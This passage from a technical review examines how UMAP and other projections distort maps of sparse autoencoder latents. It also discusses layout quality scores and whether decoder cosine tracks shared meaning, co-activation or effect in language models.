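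*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the analysis on decoder matrices, using dictionaries trained on text embeddings of astronomy and machine-learning abstracts. Neither the original sorting method nor a standard algorithm for reordering matrices revealed any meaningful blocks or clusters. The repeat used a different kind of model and a different matrix, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. It also removed the length cue, because training resets every decoder vector to length 1 after each step.

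The same study did find groups when it clustered the latents by which abstracts they fired on. A typical family had five to seven members, with a broad parent latent and several narrower children that fire alongside it. Between 23% and 41% of the latents belonged to a clearly interpretable family, depending on the dictionary. The mismatch plausibly arises because a parent that fires with its child already supplies what the two have in common. The child's decoder direction then only has to add what is distinctive, so it can lie well away from the directions of the parent and the other children, and a real family could fail to form an island on a map.

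Clustering on cosines is also difficult because the clusters vary widely in size. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports very uneven clusters from this approach, and the clusters in the Mistral 7B study of weekdays were also uneven. Colouring every cluster on a map in the same way doesn't show that one may be a tight group of three latents and another a long, loose chain.

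Researchers who already have a set of latents in mind can test that set alone. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) does this for latents that respond to informal language in several languages. Its "island score" divides the average cosine within the set by the average absolute cosine between the set and 1,000 randomly chosen latents, with the random draw repeated five times. The paper's two-dimensional plot is only an illustration.

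The random latents had an average pairwise cosine of 0.0007 at layer 9, the same figure that Kendiukhov cited to explain Geneformer's empty map. Here it is only a baseline, and a set of related latents stands out from it.

### Pairs at the extremes

The finest detail in a map depends on how close each latent is to its nearest neighbour. The similarities that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope are well above chance but rarely extreme, so a map of those dictionaries should contain many loose associations and few near-copies. Latents in pairs with similarity above 0.97 are rare. Even 100 of them would make up only 0.04% of the dictionary in which Michaud and colleagues inspected them, and removing the dead latents would break up every pair.

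Results were different for the image model InceptionV1. Michaud and colleagues trained a dictionary of 7,680 latents on its layer mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of the latents had a nearest neighbour with very high cosine similarity. These latents could represent closely spaced values of a continuous quantity, such as the orientation of a curve, but they could also be duplicates.

The sparsity penalty explains how duplicates survive. Suppose that one latent with direction $\mathbf{u}$ should fire with strength $a$, and that the dictionary instead holds two copies of it, firing with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ that add up to $a$. The reconstruction is the same, and so is a penalty on total activity, because

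$$\lambda(a_1 + a_2) = \lambda a$$

A penalty on the number of active latents would be higher for two active latents than for one. The Gemma Scope autoencoders use this kind of penalty, while the InceptionV1 autoencoder used a penalty on total activity.

Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were also trained with a penalty on total latent activity, so some of the tight clumps on their maps could contain near-copies of a single latent. Anyone with the decoder weights could check by listing pairs of latents with cosine similarity above about 0.95 and comparing the inputs that activate each latent.

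Some related latents have nearly opposite decoder directions. Among the ten most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 Small dictionaries, Gao and colleagues often found two with a decoder cosine close to −1. A latent for the first position in a text, for example, always seemed to have an opposite. The less active latent in each pair looked uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it exists to cancel unwanted activations of the other, a sign of imperfect training. Cosine distance places the two almost as far apart as possible, although their decoder directions lie along nearly the same line.

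Li and colleagues also looked for finer patterns, in which the difference between two latents represents a relation. For example, if a fixed direction turned countries into their capitals, the difference between the Austria and Vienna latents would be parallel to the difference between the Switzerland and Bern latents. They computed the differences between all pairs of decoder vectors, clustered them and found mostly noise, which they attribute to distracting directions, such as one for word length. Removing these directions made the parallels much clearer, but that test used the model's activations for word pairs with known relations, not decoder vectors. Two pairs of points that lie parallel on a map are not evidence of a shared relation.

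### Latents that share a subspace

Neighbour lists find latents that point in similar directions, but latents that point in quite different directions can also work together. For example, suppose the model represents a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, as it seems to do with days of the week. If only one latent may fire at a time and $n$ latents are spaced evenly around the circle, the points farthest from any latent are at an angle of $\pi/n$ from the nearest one, and their reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/n)$. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, with a cosine of 0.98 between neighbours, and these would form an obvious ring or clump on a map. If two latents may fire together, four can reconstruct every point exactly, with one pointing each way along two perpendicular axes. Their pairwise cosines are 0 or −1, so they would be scattered on a map.

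*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general version of this. If fewer latents may fire at once than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents needed to represent it grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Otherwise, as many directions as the feature has dimensions are enough.

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data and found that the solution depends on the data. For points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, adding latents kept improving the autoencoders up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, as with the four latents on the circle. Michaud and colleagues think the second case is more realistic, because features in real models fire at varying strengths. If they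 are right, a feature with several dimensions will often produce no clump for UMAP to find.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used a method that groups directions by the subspace they share. It works like k-means clustering, except that each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace in place of a central point. The method assigns each decoder direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ to the cluster whose subspace contains most of its squared length,

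$$\|B_c^\top \mathbf{u}_i\|^2$$

where the columns of $B_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace of cluster $c$. It then refits each subspace to its members and repeats. Two perpendicular latents have a cosine of 0, but both lie entirely in the plane they span, so this method can put them together.

Levinson applied it to 16,384 Gemma Scope latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, once with 512 clusters and once with 768. He was looking for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, because a model could store the probabilities of three possibilities as a position in a triangle. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed his geometric screening. Their labels mostly concern grammar and style, such as grammatical person or formality, whereas the neighbourhoods Anthropic described are mostly about topics.

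As a baseline, Levinson divided the same latents at random into groups of matching sizes and applied the same screening. Three random groups passed, compared with 13 real clusters. If real clusters and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the real clusters would happen about 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the clustering finds something, though the runs with 512 and 768 clusters reuse the same latents and so aren't independent.

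He then asked whether the position in the triangle predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random ones did. Levinson treats this as his central result, but it rests on few clusters. If all 16 had the same chance of passing, all five passes would be real clusters about 29% of the time. One caption in the paper also mentions a random cluster that passed, which contradicts the rows beneath it.

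The comparison is also lenient because a position in a triangle has two independent coordinates, while a single latent's activation is one number. Several latents that each cover part of a shared subject could pass the test even if the model stores no probabilities. Testing the position against the best pair of latents would be fairer.

The 13 clusters contain at most 196 latents in total, or about 1% of the dictionary. Levinson kept only clusters that looked like triangles or tetrahedra, so the number of latents that share a subspace in some other way could be much larger. The cosines within each of the 13 clusters would show whether a neighbour-based map could display them. If most of the cosines are close to zero, the map would scatter each cluster's latents whatever its settings.

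## How the layout depends on projection choices

If the latents in Levinson's clusters are nearly perpendicular, no projection settings will place them together on a map. For latents that do have close neighbours, the projection method and its settings determine how much of the neighbourhood the map preserves. This can be measured by keeping the vectors fixed, changing one choice at a time and scoring each layout against the full decoder space.

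### Scores for a layout

Neighbour recall is the simplest score. A latent's recall is the fraction of its $k$ nearest latents in the full space that are also among its $k$ nearest in the layout, and the layout's recall is the average over all latents. Some papers call this score neighbourhood preservation or kNN recall. A layout that scattered 16,384 latents at random would have a recall of about 0.001 at $k = 15$.

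Recall gives no credit for near misses. If a latent's 16th nearest neighbour takes the place of its 15th, the score falls as much as if a completely unrelated latent had done so. Trustworthiness and continuity weight each error by how bad it is. As *ibUMAP* (2026) defines them, trustworthiness penalises points that are close in the layout but far down the full-space ranking, and continuity penalises full-space neighbours that end up far away in the layout. Call a point an intruder for latent $i$ if it is among $i$'s $k$ nearest in the layout but not in the full space. An intruder's excess is its rank among $i$'s neighbours in the full space, minus $k$. If $P$ is the total excess over all latents and the map has $N$ points, trustworthiness is

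$$T = 1 - \frac{2P}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)}$$

Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces exchanged, so it sums over the missing neighbours and uses their ranks in the layout. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect layout. Readers should check which measure a paper means, since *HyperNP* (2021) prints both formulas but swaps their meanings in the text.

To try the scores, put the six invented latents from the UMAP example on a line and set $k = 2$:

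| Latent | Position | Nearest two in the full space | Nearest two in the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (flattery) | 0 | C, A | E, D |
| E (missing brackets) | 5 | D, B | D, F |
| D (division by zero) | 7 | E, B | E, B |
| B (ferries) | 13 | A, C | A, C |
| A (bridges) | 15 | B, C | B, C |
| C (San Francisco) | 18 | A, B | A, B |

The layout keeps nine of the twelve neighbours, so recall is 0.75. The other three layout neighbours are intruders. In the full space, F is E's fourth-nearest latent, and E and D are F's fourth- and fifth-nearest. These ranks exceed $k$ by 2, 2 and 3, so $P = 7$ and trustworthiness is $1 - 7/30 \approx 0.77$. The three missing neighbours have layout ranks of 3, 4 and 5, which exceed $k$ by 6 in total, so continuity is $1 - 6/30 = 0.80$.

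Most of the loss comes from the flattery latent, whose nearest latent has a cosine of only 0.26. Placing it badly does little harm because it has no close neighbours. In a dictionary where most latents are isolated, average recall would mainly reflect those latents, so computing recall separately for latents with a close neighbour is more useful.

Trustworthiness can also be very high on a large map that preserves none of the nearest neighbours. If the 15 points nearest to each of 16,384 latents on the map are really its 16th to 30th nearest in the full space, recall is 0 but trustworthiness is 0.9995. A random layout would have a trustworthiness of about 0.5. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) reports a trustworthiness of 0.9588 for UMAP's default settings on the MNIST handwritten digits. If that figure covers all 70,000 images, an image's neighbours on the map rank, on average, about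 2,900 places too low to be among its true nearest neighbours, counting correct neighbours as zero. A few badly misplaced points probably account for much of this, but a mapmaker should still report recall too.

### Projections of sparse autoencoder latents

No published study appears to have varied UMAP's settings on a fixed set of decoder directions and scored the layouts. Researchers who worry about UMAP's distortions of latents have instead proposed other displays, which they support with examples.

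Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against mapping a whole dictionary in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. They argue that projecting thousands of dimensions into two can separate similar latents and put unrelated ones together, and that when there are too many points, some cover others. They also doubt that mapping every latent is useful when many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated concepts. They cite earlier work on projection as evidence of the distortion, but don't measure it on latents.

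Yan and colleagues' tool starts from a list of words such as "panda" or "algebra". It uses text embeddings to compare each word with the latents' written labels, and keeps the latents whose labels have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the word. The researchers loaded 1,448 everyday concepts and 1,683 academic ones, and applied them to Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The tool then draws the selected latents of one layer twice, once with UMAP and once as a ball mapper graph.

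Ball mapper chooses some latents as centres, so that every latent lies within a set distance of at least one centre. Each centre and the latents within that distance form a ball. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a latent. The tool shrinks the distance by a tenth at a time until no node holds more than five latents. Projecting to two dimensions can't change the nodes or links, because they come from distances in the full space.

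In one example, three latents for music albums share a node in the ball mapper graph. Two of them are each other's true nearest neighbours, but UMAP distorts the distance between them. Another node contains latents for sugar, honey and bees, connecting the food and animal categories. In the model's middle layers, UMAP shows two large clusters of everyday concepts where ball mapper shows several smaller ones.

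Yan and colleagues chose these examples, and they don't score either view, count how often the two differ or give their UMAP settings. Two latents in the same node can also both be close to its centre without being close to each other. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the centre, their cosine with each other can be as low as $2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$, which is almost perpendicular. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on labels means a latent with a bad label may never be displayed.

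Marcílio-Jr and Eler deal with clutter by mapping SmolLM2 latents at several levels of detail. They use HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP that they and colleagues introduced in *HUMAP* (2021). HUMAP builds UMAP's neighbour graph over all the points and starts ten random walks of ten steps from each one. The points where the most walks end become landmarks for the level above. HUMAP then links landmarks whose surroundings overlap and repeats the process to get a smaller level. A reader starts at the top level and selects some landmarks, and HUMAP draws the points they represent. The landmarks hardly move from their old positions, so the new picture resembles the old one.

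Marcílio-Jr and colleagues compared HUMAP with UMAP and two other hierarchical methods on images, single-cell data and synthetic data, running each test twenty times. HUMAP preserved fewer nearest neighbours on the datasets where broad structure matters most, and an older method, HSNE, beat it by a wide margin on the single-cell data. They accept this loss in exchange for preserving relations between groups. They also ran plain UMAP on only the points in HUMAP's top level, which gave a correct overview of the simpler datasets but missed structure in the others. A UMAP of a subset can therefore arrange points differently from the full map.

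Marcílio-Jr and Eler give examples for SmolLM2 but no scores or comparison with UMAP. One landmark represents 20 latents, which separate on the level below into programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators. Because they mapped the text of the latents' descriptions, their results don't show how well HUMAP preserves neighbours in decoder space. The autoencoder is public, so anyone could run HUMAP and UMAP on its decoder directions and compare their recall.

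*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tested UMAP's stability on other vectors from language models. Each point is a token in context, described by 16 numbers. The researchers drew the map with n_neighbors from 15 up to 1,000 on an eighth of the data (equivalent to about 8,000 on all 260,000 points) and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. This rule suits broad patterns, but on a map of latents it could discard real families of five or ten, which could easily disappear when UMAP considers thousands of neighbours.

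*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports repeated UMAP runs on activation vectors. The maps for GPT-2 were very stable, but those for a LLaMA model sometimes had stray outliers that squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. Goodfire had suggested large activations as an explanation for the isolated formatting latents on its Llama map. Large activations could not have caused the outliers in the 2025 maps, because those maps used cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

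### Where the points start

UMAP's large-scale arrangement depends heavily on its starting positions. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a circle, added a little noise, and projected them with UMAP and t-SNE, an older method that also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. They kept the default settings and changed only the starting positions. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot, and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both reproduced the circle when they started from a rough arrangement of the data, computed with spectral initialisation for UMAP and principal component analysis (PCA) for t-SNE.

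They then repeated an earlier comparison that had favoured UMAP, using three single-cell datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. One score is the correlation between pairwise distances in the full space and in the layout. The other measures reproducibility as the correlation between the positions of points in a layout of 200,000 cells and their positions in the layout of the full dataset.

| Method and start | Distance correlation in the three datasets | Reproducibility in the three datasets |
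|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

With random starts, UMAP did about as badly as t-SNE, so its apparent advantage had come from its default starting positions.

A layout can be reproducible without being faithful. On the third dataset, t-SNE with a PCA start had a reproducibility of 0.92 but a distance correlation of only 0.28. Runs that start from similar layouts tend to produce similar maps, whether or not those maps are accurate. Redrawing a map with new random seeds and the default spectral start is therefore a weak test of its large-scale arrangement.

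Later work supports this account of UMAP. *ActUp* (2023) reports that UMAP and t-SNE can't unroll a sheet rolled up in three dimensions without a spectral start. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) gives examples where UMAP keeps the overall structure from a spectral start but loses it from a PCA start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that UMAP's later steps refine the spectral solution locally and largely preserve its overall shape, but can't create an overall shape from random positions.

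These tests mostly used data with a known or fairly simple overall shape. A dictionary may have much less overall shape to preserve. In the Gemma dictionary that Li and colleagues measured, the first two principal components explain less than a tenth of the variance, so a PCA start would contain little information about where most latents belong. A spectral start might do better because it uses the neighbour graph, but nobody seems to have measured this for decoder directions.

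### Neighbour count and min_dist

UMAP's weights allow a rough calculation of how n_neighbors affects a small family. Suppose that a latent has two close relatives, both at the same distance from it, and that all other latents are much further away and equally distant. UMAP gives each relative a weight of 1. The other latents on the list then share whatever is needed to bring the total to the base-2 logarithm of n_neighbors:

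| n_neighbors | Unrelated latents on the list | Total weight of the two relatives | Total weight of the unrelated latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 12 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 47 | 2 | 3.6 |

With n_neighbors set to 5, the family stays together easily. At the default of 15, the combined pull of the unrelated latents is almost as strong as that of the relatives, and at 50 it is stronger. The family may still stay together, because the unrelated links may point in many directions and partly cancel, but it is less likely to form a separate cluster. Small values of n_neighbors are therefore worth trying when looking for families of three, though they may also produce accidental clumps.

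A layout can score well on local measures and still be a poor picture. *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) compares several projection methods. On one dataset of blood cells, UMAP with its default of 15 neighbours preserved local structure decently but produced a particularly bad picture, full of artefacts. The paper uses 50 neighbours for that dataset instead.

The min_dist setting doesn't change the graph, but it affects how convincing a cluster looks. Anthropic drew its 20,992-point map with a min_dist of 0.01, while ConceptViz uses 0.3. The same graph would look much clumpier at 0.01.

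### Other projection methods

*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared UMAP, t-SNE, TriMap and the paper's own method, PaCMAP. One test used a three-dimensional model of a mammoth skeleton, whose projections are easy to check by eye. t-SNE broke the skeleton into false clusters. UMAP did better but had trouble with the overall shape. TriMap kept the shape but lost details such as the toes. On MNIST, where the ten digit classes matter more than how they are arranged relative to each other, UMAP did well and TriMap struggled.

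Wang and colleagues trace these differences to which pairs of points exert forces on each other. UMAP's forces fade with distance, as its loss implies, and on MNIST, points 3 or more units apart in the layout barely affected each other. Most pairs were at least that far apart, so UMAP did little to position them relative to each other. It even distorted a curve that already lay in two dimensions.

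PaCMAP adds attraction between points at middling distances. To choose each such partner for a point, it draws six random points and takes the second nearest. The attraction is strong early in the run and later disappears, so the algorithm arranges the overall layout before it refines the details. TriMap preserved overall shapes well only when it started from PCA.

PaCMAP's good results on Wang and colleagues' examples are unsurprising, since they designed the method. A dictionary also has no visible correct shape to compare a map with, as a mammoth does. Redrawing a map with PaCMAP is still a useful test of claims about how large groups are positioned relative to each other, because PaCMAP uses mid-range distances that UMAP ignores. If two groups are adjacent on one map and at opposite ends of the other, their adjacency is not worth interpreting.

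The amount of white space also depends on the method. Kobak and Linderman found that when t-SNE and UMAP both had informed starts, the most striking difference was that UMAP produced denser clusters with wider gaps between them. t-SNE can produce very similar pictures if the user multiplies its attractive forces by a constant.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

Much of the debate about whether to trust such maps comes from biology, where researchers routinely plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) concludes that these plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

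They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on the page. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells in the two lists) was consistently above 0.7, which means the lists shared fewer than 14 of their 30 cells on average.

They also looked for groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far from one another. Some groups were tight and others spread out, but both kinds were scattered in the same way on the UMAP plot. In another test, two methods for merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but on the UMAP plots one looked well mixed and the other unmixed. Changing n_neighbors from 5 to 50 made whole populations of cells seem to appear or disappear in one experimental condition.

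"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a network trained to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving some of the distances between them. On two measures, the elephant layout preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected to the choice of measures, since both concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve. They added scores for neighbours and clusters. Neighbour recall for the ten nearest cells on the page was above 15% with UMAP and t-SNE, compared with under 5% for the elephant and for a plain PCA plot. More than 90% of the nearest cells on the UMAP and t-SNE plots were of the same type, compared with under 62% on the other two.

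Those cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types and got the same result. They agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis, but recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full space.

Even in the reply, neighbour recall never reached 40%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which properties matter. The elephant comparison is not a concern for readers who care about neighbours and groups, but Chari and Pachter's warning is a serious one for anyone who reads distances off a map.

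The reply is less reassuring for maps of latents than for maps of cells. A cell type can have thousands of members, so when a plot replaces a cell's true neighbour with another cell, the replacement usually has the same type. Families of latents are often tiny. In a family of six, each latent has only five relatives, so at least half of its ten nearest points on any map must come from outside the family. At a recall of 0.3, seven of a latent's ten nearest points on the map are not among its true ten nearest, and they may not concern the same subject.

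### What a layout can support

| On the page | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| Two points lie close together | They may be neighbours, and their cosine will settle it |
| A tight cluster | The latents are probably linked in the neighbour graph, though perhaps only loosely similar |
| A gap between clusters | Few or weak links cross it, and its width means very little |
| A large cluster | It has many latents, which need not be more varied than those in a small cluster |
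| Two clusters at opposite ends | Very little, since the starting positions largely decide this |
| An empty area | Nothing about which concepts the model lacks |

The row on cluster size holds because UMAP scales distances separately for each point. If all the listed neighbours of a group's latents are inside the group, halving every distance within it also halves $\rho$ and $\sigma$, so every weight stays the same. UMAP would therefore draw a group of near-copies and a group of loosely related latents at about the same size if their internal patterns of relative distances matched.

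The quickest way to check any pair or cluster is to look at the full-space neighbour list. For a whole map, colouring each point by its latent's recall shows where the map is reliable, which an average alone would hide.

A second check is to redraw the map with several seeds and with random, PCA and spectral starting positions. The layouts may be rotated or reflected, so it is easier to compare each latent's neighbours on the page across runs than to compare positions. Procrustes analysis compares whole arrangements after rotating and rescaling one layout to fit the other as closely as possible. *LambdaLens* (2026) lists Procrustes analysis among the standard tools, along with GhostUMAP, which measures how unstable each point is across repeated runs. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a way to flag doubtful layouts of cells and choose better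 settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

A shuffled control shows how many clusters the procedure produces when there are no families. It shuffles the entries within each column of the decoder matrix, so that each dimension keeps its values but each latent gets a random combination of them. It then scales the rows back to length 1 and runs the same UMAP and clustering steps. If the real directions give 250 clusters and the shuffled ones give 200, the number of clusters is poor evidence of structure. Correlations between dimensions can stretch the cloud without creating families, and shuffling removes them, so a stricter control draws random directions with the same covariance as the real ones.

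The control needs its own UMAP run. Chari and Pachter used UMAP's function for adding new data to place uniformly random points onto an existing single-cell map. The points took on a structure like that of the real cells.

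## Whether neighbours share meaning, activation and effect

A layout could pass every check for recall and stability and still be of little use, because it only reproduces distances between decoder directions. Those distances matter if latents with similar directions also have similar labels, fire on the same text or change the model's output in similar ways. Decoder cosine only partly tracks each of these.

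### Similar labels

Anthropic's maps suggest that nearby latents have related labels, but Templeton and colleagues chose the starting latents and gave no score for how closely the labels matched. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared decoder cosine with label similarity for 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 sparse autoencoders, about 700 pairs from each. Label similarity tended to rise with decoder cosine in 130 of the autoencoders, and the median Spearman correlation (1 when two rankings match exactly) was about 0.43.

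If both quantities followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that, given two pairs of latents, the pair with the higher cosine would also have the more similar labels about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So the link is real and widespread, but much weaker than the map around the Golden Gate Bridge suggests.

There is a good reason to expect such a link, which is that related concepts can share a component. Suppose a model represents "animal" along the first of three axes, adds the second axis for dogs and the third for cats. Its activations are then (1, 1, 0) for a dog, (1, 0, 1) for a cat and (1, 0, 0) for a horse. Two quite different dictionaries reconstruct all three perfectly:

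| | Separate parts | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent | (1, 0, 0), fires on all three | (1, 0, 0), fires on the horse only |
| Dog latent | (0, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Cat latent | (0, 0, 1) | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Cosine of dog and cat | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine of dog and animal | 0 | 0.71 |

The combined version is an example of absorption, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* models for one general and one specific latent. The general latent does not fire wherever the specific one does, and the specific latent's direction includes the general latent's direction. The sparsity penalty favours this because it lowers total activation. In the dog example, the total is 2 for the separate latents and 1.41 for the single combined latent.

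More generally, if a fraction $s$ of every latent's squared length lies along one common direction and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, every pair has a cosine of $s$. A cosine of 0.3 between two San Francisco latents could therefore mean that 30% of each one's squared length lies along a common San Francisco direction.

The model's activations are identical in both columns of the table, yet only the second dictionary would show a group on a map.

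In an informal experiment posted online, latents for concepts with opposite meanings did not point in opposite directions. The researchers searched the labels of Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and picked 20 pairs of opposite concepts. Where a concept had several latents, they computed the cosine for every combination. The average cosine for the opposites was close to that of 20 randomly chosen pairs.

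An average cosine near zero doesn't show that the model treats opposites as unrelated. Happiness and sadness are both emotions and appear in similar sentences, so their latents could share one component and differ in the sign of another. For example, the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0.

The researchers also searched each dictionary for its most similar and most opposite pairs, and the results give more reason to doubt that the maps reflect meaning. The closest pair at layer 10, with a cosine of 0.92, had labels about weather and scientific terminology. One of the three closest pairs at layer 20 made obvious sense: two latents for the word "the", with a cosine of 0.83. The most opposite pair at layer 10, with a cosine of −0.99, was a latent for "Great" in titles and one for converting measurements.

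Cosines this extreme can't be due to chance in 2,304 dimensions, so the labels must be missing whatever connects these latents. Some of the latents may be dead or nearly dead, like one member of every near-identical pair that Michaud and colleagues inspected. At layer 20, the two most opposite pairs each include a latent for the beginning of a text and resemble the cancelling pairs that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2. Checking how often each latent fires would show how many of these pairs are artefacts of training.

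Decoder neighbours can also be similar in abstractness without sharing a topic. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) lists the ten nearest neighbours of each of six latents, once by decoder cosine and once by the similarity of their written labels. The neighbours by label are close to paraphrases of one another, but vary widely in nonlocality, the paper's measure of how abstract a latent is. The neighbours by decoder cosine have similar nonlocality, though they need not share the original latent's topic. Someone judging neighbours by topic alone would count the off-topic ones as failures, although six latents are only an illustration.

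Some tests of labelling methods assume that latents' labels should be about as similar as their directions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) takes the tenth of latent pairs with the lowest decoder cosines and measures the share whose labels are among the most similar tenth. It treats a high share as a fault in the labels. The share would be 10% if direction and label were unrelated. But the score would also penalise correct labels for related latents with perpendicular or opposite directions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a more direct test as a baseline. It gives each new latent the label of the most similar latent in a training set. How well these borrowed labels predict the new latents' activations is a fair measure of how much meaning neighbours share.

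### Activation on the same inputs

Two latents could be related because they fire on the same text. If $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their activations, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* measures this by

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\, h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

where the sums run over a large sample of inputs $x$. The measure is 1 when two latents always fire together in a fixed proportion and 0 when they never fire together. The paper proves that decoder cosine and $\rho$ don't constrain each other, even in a dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly. The proof consists of two small constructions.

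In the first construction, every activation is a multiple $z$ of one direction. One latent fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and another when $z$ is above 2. They have the same decoder direction, so their cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so $\rho$ is 0.

An ordinary ReLU encoder couldn't produce exactly this pair, because a latent that depends on $z$ alone can't switch on and then off again as $z$ grows. A second dimension solves the problem. Let the activation be $(z, c)$, where $z$ is between 0 and 4 and gives the strength of the word "the", and $c$ is 1 in physics texts and −1 in mathematics texts. Define two latents, both with decoder direction (1, 0):

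$$h_{\text{physics}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z + 2c - 2), \qquad h_{\text{maths}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2c - 2)$$

In a physics text, the first latent for "the" equals $z$, and the second is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 4) = 0$. In a mathematics text, their values swap. Two other latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$ with directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), encode the subject. The reconstruction is perfect, and the two latents for "the" have decoder directions with a cosine of 1 but never fire together. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in different subjects, so something similar may well happen in practice.

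In the other construction, every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), and two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fire with strength $z$. Their cosine is 0 and $\rho$ is 1. Training would probably not keep both latents, because a single latent along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ would reconstruct the same activations with a total activity of $1.41z$ instead of $2z$, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Replacing the pair of "the" latents with a single latent for "the" would not lower the penalty, because the total activity and the number of active latents would stay the same.

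The theorem therefore concerns what perfect reconstruction allows, and what training produces has to be measured. In the comparison of two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder cosine tracked activation similarity closely for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The link is less clear below 0.5, where most neighbours on a map are, though Li and colleagues' lobes show some agreement between decoder position and activation at the scale of a whole dictionary.

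Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested decoder cosine on colours, days of the week and temperatures, three families of concepts known to vary continuously in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the top three latents for each family and computed the similarity of every pair in five ways. A good measure should give high values within a family and low values between families.

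| Measure | Source | Did it separate the families? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Weights | No |
| Pearson correlation of activation strengths | Activations | No |
| Pointwise mutual information | Activations | Less cleanly than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation (how often one fires when the other does) | Activations | Yes |
| Ising coupling | Activations | Yes |

An Ising model is a model from physics for many on-off units that influence each other. Write $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model assigns each pattern of firing a probability

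$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $b_i$ account for how often each latent fires, which leaves the couplings $J_{ij}$ to describe direct links between pairs. For two latents on their own, the coupling is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \frac{m_{11}\, m_{00}}{m_{10}\, m_{01}}$$

where the four counts are those in the phi coefficient, taken over tokens instead of blocks. Three invented pairs, in which each latent fires on 2,000 of 200,000 tokens, show why this finds families that a correlation misses:

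| Tokens on which both fire | Correlation | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 20 (the number expected by chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.75 |

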